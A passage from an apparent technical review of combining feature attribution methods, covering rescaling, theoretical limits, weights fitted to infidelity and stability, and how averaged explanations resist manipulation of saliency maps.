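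Decker and colleagues and *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) both use weights of this kind, which are nonnegative and sum to one. They choose the weights to score well on a quality measure such as faithfulness or stability, so that measure, rather than the user's question, determines how much each baseline or rule counts.

### What rescaling, absolute values and ranks remove

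Researchers usually process the scores before averaging methods. Dividing each attribution by its own total changes the weight each method gets in the mixture. In the small example, the two contribution rows become (0.43, 0.57) and (1, 0), which average to about (0.71, 0.29). Weighting the zero baseline 30% and the mean baseline 70% gives the same shares. The method with the smaller total always gains weight, because its scores are divided by a smaller number.

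The weights also change from one input to the next. At (1, 8) the totals are 11 and 7, and the same procedure weights the baselines 39% and 61%. Two loan applicants with rescaled averages would be compared with different references, and neither could tell from the scores. Dividing each method's scores by one constant for the whole dataset keeps the weights fixed.

Taking absolute values loses more information. The models $3a + b$ and $3a - b$ have slopes of (3, 1) and (3, −1), so their unsigned gradients are identical. For this reason, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) excludes unsigned gradients from its account of explanations as approximations of the model. Unsigned contributions also no longer add up to a difference in output.

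Ranking also discards the sizes of the scores. The zero baseline ranks $b$ above $a$ and the mean baseline ranks $a$ above $b$, so averaging the ranks gives a tie, even though $a$ has the higher average score, 3 versus 2.

In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to say whether scores are signed, normalised, clipped or smoothed. A consensus explanation needs this information for every method it combines. For example, three of the five methods that Rieger and Hansen combine (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation) belong to Koenen and Wright's sensitivity group, while Integrated Gradients measures contributions and Grad-CAM scores regions of a late layer. The average of all five is mostly a blend of slopes. Sarpong and Commey also report that guided backpropagation fails a basic check, because its heat maps do not change enough when the model's weights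 are replaced with random numbers. Part of the average may therefore have little to do with the model.

### Is disagreement uncertainty about one answer?

Rieger and Hansen see the large number of methods as a sign of uncertainty about what the explanation is. On this view, each method gives an imperfect version of the same explanation, and averaging them can also highlight features that a single method would miss.

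Some methods that disagree are estimating the same quantity. Two runs of KernelSHAP with different random samples estimate the same number. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also have nearly the same purpose, splitting the output relative to zero among the features, but gradient times input relies on the slope at a single point. For $f = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output is 0.993 above its value at zero. Integrated Gradients gives the feature all of that, while gradient times input gives it 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. Their average, 0.51, is much more accurate than gradient times input, but there is no reason to prefer it to the exact answer from Integrated Gradients.

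Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreements are of another kind. In their view, disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise it reflects those choices. They recommend checking in order:

1. Do both methods explain the same output, with the same definition of a feature?
2. Do their value functions and baselines match?
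3. How large is each method's approximation error, measured against a run with a bigger budget?

Only a disagreement that survives all of these checks counts as substantive.

One of Koenen and Wright's experiments supports the idea that the methods suit different questions. They simulated 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome, and tested whether each method ranked those ten highest. The plain gradient had been useless for dividing a prediction among the features, but it was almost perfect here when the effects were linear or categorical. It is a poor measure of how much a feature contributed but a good indicator of whether the model uses it. Averaging the gradient with a contribution method gives a score that is neither a measure of contribution nor an indicator of use.

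Averaging can make sense when a user has a clear question but no clear baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the choice of baseline visibly changed the results of Integrated Gradients, and concluded that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model. A user without that knowledge might reasonably spread the weight over several baselines, as a forecaster spreads probability over several outcomes. Koenen and Wright's results give this some support, since the Shapley methods, which use many baselines, separated relevant from irrelevant features better than single-baseline methods did.

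But this argument only supports mixing baselines within one method, with weights the user has deliberately chosen. It doesn't justify adding gradients or heat maps. Even a deliberate mixture hides information. In the small example, a score of 2 for $b$ doesn't show that $b$ is the most important feature compared with zero and irrelevant compared with the average case. With only two or three plausible baselines, I think showing the separate rows is better than averaging them.

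### No free lunch, for averages too

Two theorems imply that no feature attribution method is right everywhere. Both also apply to averages of methods, so they don't favour combining several methods over using one.

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, fit a simple linear model to the model being explained. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they fit it over and in how they measure the error. SmoothGrad uses inputs with random noise added, Integrated Gradients uses points on the line between zero and the input, and LIME and KernelSHAP use copies with some features switched off.

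Their no-free-lunch theorem states that, unless the model is linear, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other. Its error there is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the worst-case error of the best linear model over all inputs. To prove this, consider the input where a given linear explanation has its largest error. By the definition of $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, that error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, so the explanation fits badly in a neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to this one.

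The theorem applies to any linear explanation, regardless of how it was produced. The average of several linear models is a linear model, so the theorem applies to it too.

For the one-feature model $f = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the gradient gives a slope of 2 and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives a slope of 1. Their average is 1.5.

| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Average |
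|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 1.1 | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| from 1 to 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| from 1 to 3 | +8 | +4 | +2 | +3 |

The average is worse than the gradient for a small change and worse than Integrated Gradients for removing the feature. For the large change, all three are badly wrong. Han and colleagues conclude that the user should specify the neighbourhood, because the linear explanation fitted to it has the smallest error there. Mixing in another linear explanation can't reduce that error.

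An average can still be the best fit for a mixture of neighbourhoods. SmoothGrad's score is the mean slope over its noisy copies, so averaging its scores at two noise levels gives the best fit, by the same measure, to an equal mixture of the two neighbourhoods, much like mixing baselines. This doesn't generally hold for LIME and KernelSHAP, because they fit regressions, and the average of two regressions is generally not the regression on the pooled data.

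The theorem also helps to explain results on removal tests. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest, since changing them should barely affect the model's output if the method is good. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced these features with zeros. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added small amounts of noise. An average's score on such a test will depend partly on how many of the methods in it suit the test.

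### The impossibility theorem, and when an average falls under it

Bilodeau and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether an attribution reveals how the model behaves near the input, such as whether slightly raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

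For such methods, and for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input, such as a rising output, and any score for the feature, there is a model with both. Its function has that behaviour near the input and bends further away so that its average over the baselines produces the score. Another model can have a falling output near the input and receive the same score.

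On the models constructed in the proof, all complete and linear methods with the same baselines give identical scores, but those scores contain no information about the local behaviour. The proof therefore doesn't show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite this result as a reason why disagreement is unavoidable.

A weighted average stays within the theorem's reach if three conditions hold:

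- every member is complete and linear
- the weights add up to one
- the members share their baselines, or the weights are fixed in advance

When the methods being averaged share baselines, each method's scores add up to the same total, so the averaged scores do too. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the methods already agree. When the baselines differ and the weights are fixed, the average is complete and linear with respect to the mixture of baselines. Bilodeau and colleagues define SHAP and Integrated Gradients over a distribution of baselines, so their theorem already includes such mixtures. Rescaling each attribution by its own total breaks completeness. Adding the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME takes the average out of the class the theorem covers, because those methods lack the required properties.

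An average outside the class can still be uninformative. The gradient alone reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, but averaging it equally with SHAP can lose this information. Suppose one model has a slope of +1 near the input and another has a slope of −1. The construction in the proof allows a SHAP score of −1 for the first and +1 for the second, so the average is zero for both. A user who sees only the average can't tell the rising model from the falling one, but could if the gradient were shown separately.

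These are worst cases, and trained networks may not resemble them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten retrained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted local behaviour about as well as random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. Averaging methods that are all near chance is unlikely to help much.

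For questions this specific, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on altered inputs instead. In their example, they test whether a group of ten pixels, such as a watermark, affects the output. They assume the output can't change faster than the input. If a 5% change in the pixels then changes the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

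## Can the weights be chosen so that the combination beats every single method?

Yes, the combination can beat every single method on the measure used to choose the weights. Plain averaging often loses to the best single method because it gives a poor method as much influence as a good one. Decker and colleagues instead compute new weights for every prediction, choosing them to minimise a quality measure such as infidelity. On that measure, the best possible weights do at least as well as every method in the group. It is harder to say whether a better score means a more accurate explanation.

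### From a quality measure to a set of weights

The procedure starts with $k$ attributions $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ for one prediction. Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of each score and divide by the largest score in its map, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. The combination is a weighted mean:

$$\phi^\omega = \sum_{i=1}^k \omega_i\,\phi^i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^k \omega_i = 1$$

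The procedure works for any quality measure of the form

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\gamma_1\phi - \gamma_2\|^2$$

Here $\gamma_1$ turns the attribution into a prediction by taking weighted sums of its scores, $\gamma_2$ is the correct value of that prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of both. A lower $Q$ is better. Infidelity has this form. If $I$ is a random perturbation of the input, setting $\gamma_1 = I^\top$ and $\gamma_2 = f(x) - f(x - I)$ gives

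$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

In the experiments, $I$ marks a random 20% of the image. The predicted change is the sum of the scores in that area, and the observed change is how much the model's output falls when a blurred copy of the image replaces that area.

Let $e_i = \gamma_1\phi^i - \gamma_2$ be the error of method $i$ on one draw. Because the weights add up to one, the combination's error is the weighted mean of the methods' errors, $\sum_i \omega_i e_i$. Squaring it and averaging over the draws gives

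$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i\sum_j \omega_i\,\omega_j\,A_{ij} = \omega^\top A\,\omega, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e_j]$$

The diagonal entries of $A$ are the methods' own scores. Each other entry measures how much the errors of two methods overlap. It is large when both err in the same direction on the same draws, near zero when their errors are unrelated, and negative when they tend to err in opposite directions.

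Choosing the weights now means minimising this quadratic form over non-negative weights that sum to one. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one and standard software solves it quickly. A sum of quadratic forms is also a quadratic form, so the same procedure can optimise several measures at once. The default version minimises infidelity plus a measure of instability.

### Two methods, worked by hand

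Suppose that one method scores 4, another scores 2, and their error overlap is 1. If the weaker method gets weight $w$, the combination scores

$$Q(w) = 4w^2 + 2(1-w)^2 + 2w(1-w)$$

$Q$ is lowest at $w = 0.25$, where $Q = 0.25 + 1.125 + 0.375 = 1.75$. The combination beats both methods, although one of them is twice as bad as the other.

If the overlap is 2.5, the last term becomes $5w(1-w)$ and the formula has its minimum at $w = -0.5$. Negative weights are not allowed, so the best choice is $w = 0$, which uses only the better method.

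| Error overlap | Best weights | Score with best weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 2.75 |

However many methods there are, mixing them beats the best single method $b$ only if some other method's overlap with $b$ is smaller than $b$'s own score. Moving a small weight $t$ from $b$ to another method $i$ changes the score by about $2t(A_{ib} - A_{bb})$, which doesn't depend on $i$'s own score. A fairly bad method can therefore improve the combination if its mistakes differ from $b$'s, and a fairly good one may add nothing.

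A negative weight would do better in the second row. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 also give 1.75, because subtracting the weaker method cancels some of the error the two methods share. But the result would no longer be a mixture of the explanations.

### What the theorems guarantee

The exact minimum score over all allowed weights is no higher than the best single method's score, because giving that method all the weight is an allowed choice. This holds without any assumptions about the methods or about a true explanation.

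The improvement theorem of Decker and colleagues makes a different comparison:

$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i\,Q(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \omega_i\,\|\gamma_1(\phi^i - \phi^\omega)\|^2\right]$$

This is a weighted version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, and it holds for any weights. In the example with overlap 1, the weighted mean of the two scores is 2.5 and the spread is 0.75, so the combination scores 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75. Whether the combination beats the best member, and not just the weighted mean, depends on optimising the weights.

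In practice, nobody knows $A$ exactly. The procedure estimates it from $m$ random perturbations, so the fitted weights $\hat\omega$ may miss the optimum. A second theorem limits the loss. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_\omega Q(\phi^\omega) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the sizes of the perturbations and errors. The limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The number of methods has little effect, since going from seven to fourteen raises the limit by about 4% at 95% confidence.

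However, the theorem guarantees nothing at the sample size the researchers used. In the proof, $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error any of the methods can make. With seven methods, 50 samples and 95% confidence, the limit is about 3.9 times that largest error, and no choice of weights could produce an error that large. The limit only starts to rule anything out at about 770 samples, so the evidence for using 50 comes from the experiments.

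### What the experiments found

Decker and colleagues combined seven attribution methods on 500 ImageNet photographs and five networks, two of them transformers (DeiT and SwinT) and three convolutional. For each image, they fitted the combination weights on 50 random perturbations and measured infidelity on 200 new ones.

| Network | Best single method | Plain averaging | Weights fitted to infidelity |
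|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

Plain averaging did worse than the best single method on every network, though sometimes only slightly. The fitted weights beat the best single method by 7% to 13%, so 50 samples were enough for these images. They also beat it on four smaller datasets, three of them medical, where the best single method was Integrated Gradients, gradient saliency or VarGrad, depending on the dataset. VarGrad scores pixels by how much their gradients vary near the input.

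The combinations still predicted the models' behaviour poorly. The correlation between the predicted and observed changes in output rose from 0.311 to 0.372 on DeiT and from 0.388 to 0.406 on DenseNet121, and it didn't exceed 0.481 on any of the five networks.

Part of the gain may come from choosing a good method for each image rather than from combining methods. The weights vary by image, while each single-method baseline in the table uses the same method for all 500 images. A fairer baseline would use the same 50 samples to pick one method for each image, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

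The preprocessing may also have hurt the results of some single methods, because taking absolute values makes evidence against a class count as evidence for it. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP all produce signed scores, and all three did worse than plain averaging on every network in the table.

Combining more than three methods brought little extra benefit. On 100 images and a ResNet18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three and 2.43 with five, then stopped improving. In Mahlau and Nolde's tests of plain averaging, adding weaker methods sometimes made the result worse, but when the weights are chosen, a useless method can get a weight of zero. Combining three gradient-based methods with three that alter the input gave an infidelity of 2.76, compared with 2.82 and 2.92 for the two groups separately.

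Fitting the weights to infidelity took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. The default version took 8 to 39 seconds because measuring stability requires rerunning every method on altered copies of the image.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

A combination is of little use if it scores well only on the measure used to fit it. Decker and colleagues therefore took weights that were fitted by blurring pixels and measured their infidelity on a ResNet18 when the pixels were replaced in other ways. When zeros replaced the pixels, the fitted weights had an infidelity of 2.82 (lower is better), against 3.14 for the best single method and 3.16 for plain averaging. When the image's mean value replaced them, the scores were 2.78, 3.10 and 3.23.

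ROAD (Remove and Debias) is a removal test that replaces the deleted pixels with noisy estimates. The table shows how far the network's score for the correct class falls, and a bigger fall is better.

| ResNet18 | Fall after removing 10% | Fall after removing 30% | Mean fall, 10% to 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 3.09 | 6.79 | 9.84 |
| Plain averaging | 2.21 | 5.68 | 9.57 |
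| Weights fitted to infidelity | 2.66 | 6.12 | 9.50 |
| Weights fitted to infidelity and stability | 3.30 | 7.14 | 10.25 |
| Weights fitted to stability | 3.36 | 7.17 | 10.37 |

The weights fitted to faithfulness did worse than the best single method on this other test of faithfulness, and slightly worse than plain averaging on the mean fall. The weights fitted to stability beat the best single method, although stability is not directly related to what the test measures. One likely reason is that guided backpropagation and VarGrad, the two most stable single methods on this network, were also the two best on ROAD. Stability might be a poor guide to choosing weights for a different group of methods.

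The paper reports that one of its three sets of weights always came first, but someone who has to choose a set in advance would want the same one to win each time. The joint weights come closest, since they beat the best single method on both infidelity and ROAD for this network. But they optimise a sum of two measures, which doesn't guarantee a win on either one, and on two of the medical datasets they scored slightly worse on infidelity than the best single method (11.80 against 11.60 on blood cells, and 0.322 against 0.321 on skin lesions).

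### Why the weights differ so much between images

For most methods, the joint weights ranged from 0 to 1 across images, and different networks favoured different methods. Decker and colleagues see this as evidence that no single method explains every prediction.

Sampling noise could cause some of this variation. If two methods give nearly the same map, the score barely depends on how the weight is split between them, so a few different samples could shift weight from one to the other. Refitting the weights for the same image on new samples would show how much of the variation is noise.

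One experiment suggests that the variation in the weights isn't all noise. The researchers combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they segmented the image and how strongly they limited the number of important segments. The versions with few important segments got significantly more weight when the object filled less than a fifth of the picture than when it filled more than three fifths. A small object should need fewer segments, so the weights changed in a sensible direction.

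Even sensible variation in the weights makes explanations harder to compare. One heat map may be mostly SmoothGrad and the next mostly Grad-CAM, so a brighter area in the second may reflect a change of method. A user would need to see the weights with each explanation.

### The measure decides what the combination explains

The strongest evidence for fitted weights comes from infidelity, but that measure depends on a choice of baseline and a way of removing features. For example, the model $3a + b$ at the input (1, 4) has contributions of (3, 4) compared with zeros and (3, 0) compared with the average input. If the measure removes one feature at a time and compares the feature's score with the fall in output, it favors (3, 4) when removal sets the feature to zero and (3, 0) when removal sets it to its average.

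- If zeros replace the removed feature, the output falls by 3 or 4, and all the weight goes to the zero baseline.
- If average values replace it, the output falls by 3 or 0, and all the weight goes to the average baseline.
- If each replacement is used half the time, each method scores 4, their error overlap is zero, and equal weights score 2.

In the last case, the combination (3, 2) beats both methods by a wide margin because the measure mixes the two baselines equally and the weights reproduce that mixture. If the measure mixed the baselines differently, the weights would be different for the same model and input.

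Sarpong and Commey report that, for any fixed distribution of perturbations, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the solution to a least-squares problem. If low infidelity were the only aim, one could solve for the scores directly, without existing attribution methods. Combining methods still has a practical advantage, because 50 samples can estimate seven weights far better than they can estimate tens of thousands of pixel scores.

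The number of features removed at once also matters. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega describe a loan model in which a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the predicted risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values of the four factors are, in that order, 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, while removing each factor on its own lowers the risk by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5.

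If the infidelity measure removes one factor at a time, the second set of scores is perfect and gets all the weight. If it removes all four together, the risk falls by 9.5, and the Shapley values get all the weight because they add up to exactly that, while the other scores add up to 13.5. An applicant told the top two reasons for a refusal would hear about late payments and inquiries under one version of infidelity, and about credit history and credit use under the other.

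Shanklin, Němeček and Biega also construct a case in which three measures each prefer a different attribution. Their model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Here, sufficiency keeps the two highest-scoring features and comprehensiveness deletes them.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
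| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Fitting the weights to infidelity would select the top row, which is the worst of the three on both other measures. The paper argues that each measure tests a different claim, for instance that the scores predict changes in output or that the model depends on the top features, so such conflicts are not errors in measuring one underlying quantity.

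The transfer results only partly resolve this objection. Weights fitted with blurring also beat the best single method when the removed areas were filled with zeros or the mean value, so the gain doesn't depend on one choice of replacement. But all three versions of the test remove random areas and check the sum of the scores. ROAD tests whether the highest-scoring pixels matter most, and the combination lost its advantage over the best single method on that test.

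Shanklin, Němeček and Biega propose justifying the measure by the explanation's purpose. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and one of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. They argue that this supports using a reference close to the approval threshold. Someone fitting weights for these notices could therefore perturb an application by replacing its values with those of a barely approved applicant. The weights would then be fitted to a deliberately chosen question, though the legal example doesn't settle how to treat features that act together.

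### Weights from simpler rules

Most other schemes score each method separately and turn the scores into weights, ignoring the error overlap. In the two-method example, weights inversely proportional to the scores would be ⅓ and ⅔ whatever the overlap. With an overlap of 1, the combination scores 1.78, which is almost optimal, but with an overlap of 2.5 it scores 2.44, which is worse than the better method alone.

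Bhatt, Weller and Moura lose the overlap in another way. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, they look for the weights that make an explanation least sensitive to small changes in the input. They minimise an upper limit on the combination's sensitivity, the weighted mean of the methods' sensitivities. This mean is always lowest when the least sensitive method gets all the weight, so the optimised combination is just that method. They also propose ways to make a combination simpler, measuring complexity by how widely the scores are spread over the features, and they describe faithfulness as harder still to aggregate.

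*Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations* (Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa, 2021) scores the methods on several criteria and lets the user decide how much each one counts. Favouring consistency between models made the combination of LIME and SHAP more consistent, but favouring stability did not make it more stable overall than SHAP.

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) rate LIME, SHAP and Anchor (a method that finds rules sufficient for a prediction) on complexity, stability and faithfulness. They use a standard decision-making formula to give more weight to methods whose ratings are close to the best observed values and far from the worst. They then use these weights to combine the methods' feature rankings, scoring each feature as one over the square of its rank.

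The aim was only for the combination not to come last on any criterion. It mostly succeeded on five tabular datasets, but with one of the two weighting formulas it had the worst average rank for faithfulness on a credit dataset, 3.1 out of 4. SHAP alone was the most stable on every dataset. These averages come from at most ten predictions per dataset, and the breast cancer data was the only dataset with any statistically significant differences in faithfulness. The combination did best on the complexity score, but this is also weak evidence, because the score is identical for all rankings without ties and so measures only how methods handle tied features.

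*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. It converts scores to ranks and checks, for every pair of methods, whether inputs with the most similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under the other. The quadratic form does almost the reverse. If two methods make identical errors and a third is equally accurate but makes unrelated ones, minimising infidelity gives the third method half the weight, while AGREE would give it the least.

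The combined scores were tested as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor. For explanations of individual predictions, the weighted combination matched or beat plain rank averaging on seven of eight datasets, but it brought no real gain for explanations of whole models. This evidence is indirect, since the features that help a nearest-neighbour predictor may not be the ones the neural network used.

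By 2025, Pirie had stopped basing the weights on agreement, because it reflected an explanation's quality only indirectly. In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, the weights instead depend on how smoothly a method's explanations change along a path between the input and a similar case. The weighted and plain averages both consistently scored better on infidelity than the median and the single most robust explanation. Pirie gives no figures for the difference between the two averages, so it is unclear whether the weighting helped.

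## Does combining methods make explanations more stable or harder to manipulate?

Two photographs that look identical and get the same label from a network can have very different attribution heat maps. This instability makes explanations hard to rely on, and someone who wants to hide how a model works can exploit it. Combined explanations are usually more stable than those from a typical single method, and in one experiment they were also harder to manipulate. Neither finding shows that combined explanations are more accurate.

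### Measuring how much an explanation moves

Decker and colleagues use two measures. Let $\phi(x)$ be the attribution for an input $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small random change to that input. Average sensitivity is the typical distance that the attribution moves:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{AVG} = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x + \varepsilon)\|$$

Maximum sensitivity is the largest distance over all changes up to a given size $\delta$:

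$$\mathrm{SENS}_{MAX} = \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \delta}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x + \varepsilon)\|$$

Lower values mean more stable explanations. The researchers estimate both measures from 200 random changes per image, so their maximum is the worst result among those 200. Someone deliberately searching for a damaging change could find one that destabilizes the explanation more.

Averaging methods also averages their movements. If $d_j$ is the movement of method $j$, then

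$$\Big\|\frac{1}{J}\sum_j d_j\Big\| \le \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|d_j\|$$

because an average of several vectors is never longer than their average length. On both measures, the plain average is therefore at least as stable as its members are on average. It can even be more stable than all of them:

| | Scores for the original input | Scores for the changed input | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.14 |
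| Method B | 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.425, 0.325, 0.25 | 0.425, 0.325, 0.25 | 0 |

The movements cancel here because they are equal and opposite. If both methods had moved in the same direction, the average would have moved as far as each of them did.

### What Decker and colleagues found

Decker and colleagues combined seven gradient-based methods (six on MLPMixer, where guided backpropagation doesn't apply) and measured sensitivity on 500 ImageNet photographs and five networks. The table shows average sensitivity. The results in its last column use weights chosen for each image to minimise the squared version of the same measure.

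| Network | Mean of the single methods | Best single method | Plain averaging | Weights fitted to stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.809 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.678 | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.776 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.899 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLPMixer | 0.901 | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |

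Plain averaging was 26% to 35% more stable than its member methods were on average, but it beat the best single method only on MobileNetV2. The seven methods were closest in stability on that network, with scores from 0.747 to 1.029. On VGG16 the scores ranged from 0.515 to 0.994, and averaging guided backpropagation with much less stable methods gave a less stable result than using it alone. AGG-Var, which lowers the scores of pixels on which the methods disagree, was slightly more stable than the plain average on every network, but it also beat the best single method only on MobileNetV2.

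The same pattern appeared on four smaller datasets, where the group did not include guided backpropagation. Plain averaging beat every individual method on three of them. On the skin lesion images, VarGrad alone scored 0.390, which was better than the average (0.475) and almost the same as the fitted weights (0.389), so combining methods helped very little.

The fitted weights beat the best single method on all five networks, by 15% to 32%. They also did best on maximum sensitivity, which the fitting did not target (0.543 on VGG16, against 0.650 for guided backpropagation and 0.734 for plain averaging). However, the fitting holds the weights fixed while the image changes. Refitting them for the altered image could change the explanation more, since the best weights vary a lot between images.

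### Can an average resist deliberate manipulation?

Random changes are a milder test than a deliberate attack. Rieger and Hansen considered an attacker who alters an image so that its heat map resembles a false one the attacker has chosen, while the image keeps its label and looks the same to a person. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, as well as which methods are averaged and in what proportions, but can change only the image.

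The test used 100 images and a VGG16 network. The averaged explanation combined gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, and the attacker targeted each explanation separately. Maps from different methods resemble one another to different degrees even before an attack, so the researchers measured how much closer the attack brought each map to the one the attacker had chosen. A value of 0 means the attack brought the map no closer.

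| Explanation under attack | Gain in correlation with the chosen map | Gain in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Change in squared error (billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | −3.25 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.49 | −1.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | −1.76 |
| Plain average | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.89 |

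The average resisted manipulation best on all three measures, though it nearly tied with saliency on squared error. Rieger and Hansen trust squared error least because it poorly matched visible changes in the maps and a few extreme pixels can dominate it.

A gain of 0.54 is still large. The workshop paper's abstract calls the network "robust against manipulation", which is too strong when the attack moved the map more than half the way on a correlation scale. The comparison may also overstate the average's robustness. The altered images differed less from the originals when the average was the target (a mean squared difference of 0.0013, against 0.0027 to 0.0110 for the single methods). Rieger and Hansen read this as further evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the attack on the average was weaker.

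The attacker also tried to make a central square covering a quarter of the picture look irrelevant. In the 2019 paper, the average kept 31% of the square's original relevance, while single methods kept 2% to 21%. In the 2020 workshop paper, the average kept 14% and single methods kept 1% to 6%. The average did better in both versions, but the attacker still erased most of the relevance.

Explanations are harder to manipulate when the attacker doesn't know which method the user will run. Images altered to fool guided backpropagation had much less effect on the map from layer-wise relevance propagation. Rieger and Hansen suggest that this limited carry-over, together with the smoothing from averaging, explains the result.

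### What later work adds to the manipulation result

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists averaging among the defences and says it works because the attacker targets a single method. This understates what the experiment tested, since Rieger and Hansen's attacker also targeted the average itself. But the survey describes attacks on one gradient-based method that fool others, so an average of only gradient-based methods may have less protection than the limited carry-over between methods on VGG16 suggests.

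The larger weakness is the assumption that the attacker can't change the model. Rieger and Hansen motivate their work with a company that wants to hide discriminatory hiring, and such a company would normally control its own model. They acknowledge that when earlier researchers manipulated a network's weights, the false explanation carried over to every method tested, so averaging those methods would also produce a false explanation. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) warns that model owners can make many standard methods understate the importance of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, with little change in the model's output.

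Some attackers try to change a model's prediction without changing its explanation, which Baniecki and Biecek call full disguise. According to *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), theoretical work on robust attribution still deals mostly with attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction. Making explanations resistant to change does not help against full disguise, because the explanation should change when the prediction does.

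Later papers sometimes state the benefit of combining methods more generally than the evidence allows. *MESD* (2026), which mixes explainers such as SHAP and LIME with chosen weights, reports that aggregation can reduce vulnerability to attack, citing the 2020 paper by Bhatt, Weller and Moura. But Rieger and Hansen say that paper aimed to reduce complexity, not vulnerability.

### Averaging ranks and penalising disputed signs

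In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested stability under ordinary variation in data rather than random noise or an attack. They made 100 copies of each case in eight tabular datasets, moving each copy slightly towards typical cases nearby so that it resembled real data. They kept the copies that the network put in the same class as the original. Their stability score is the mean Spearman correlation between the feature ranking for the original and the rankings for these copies.

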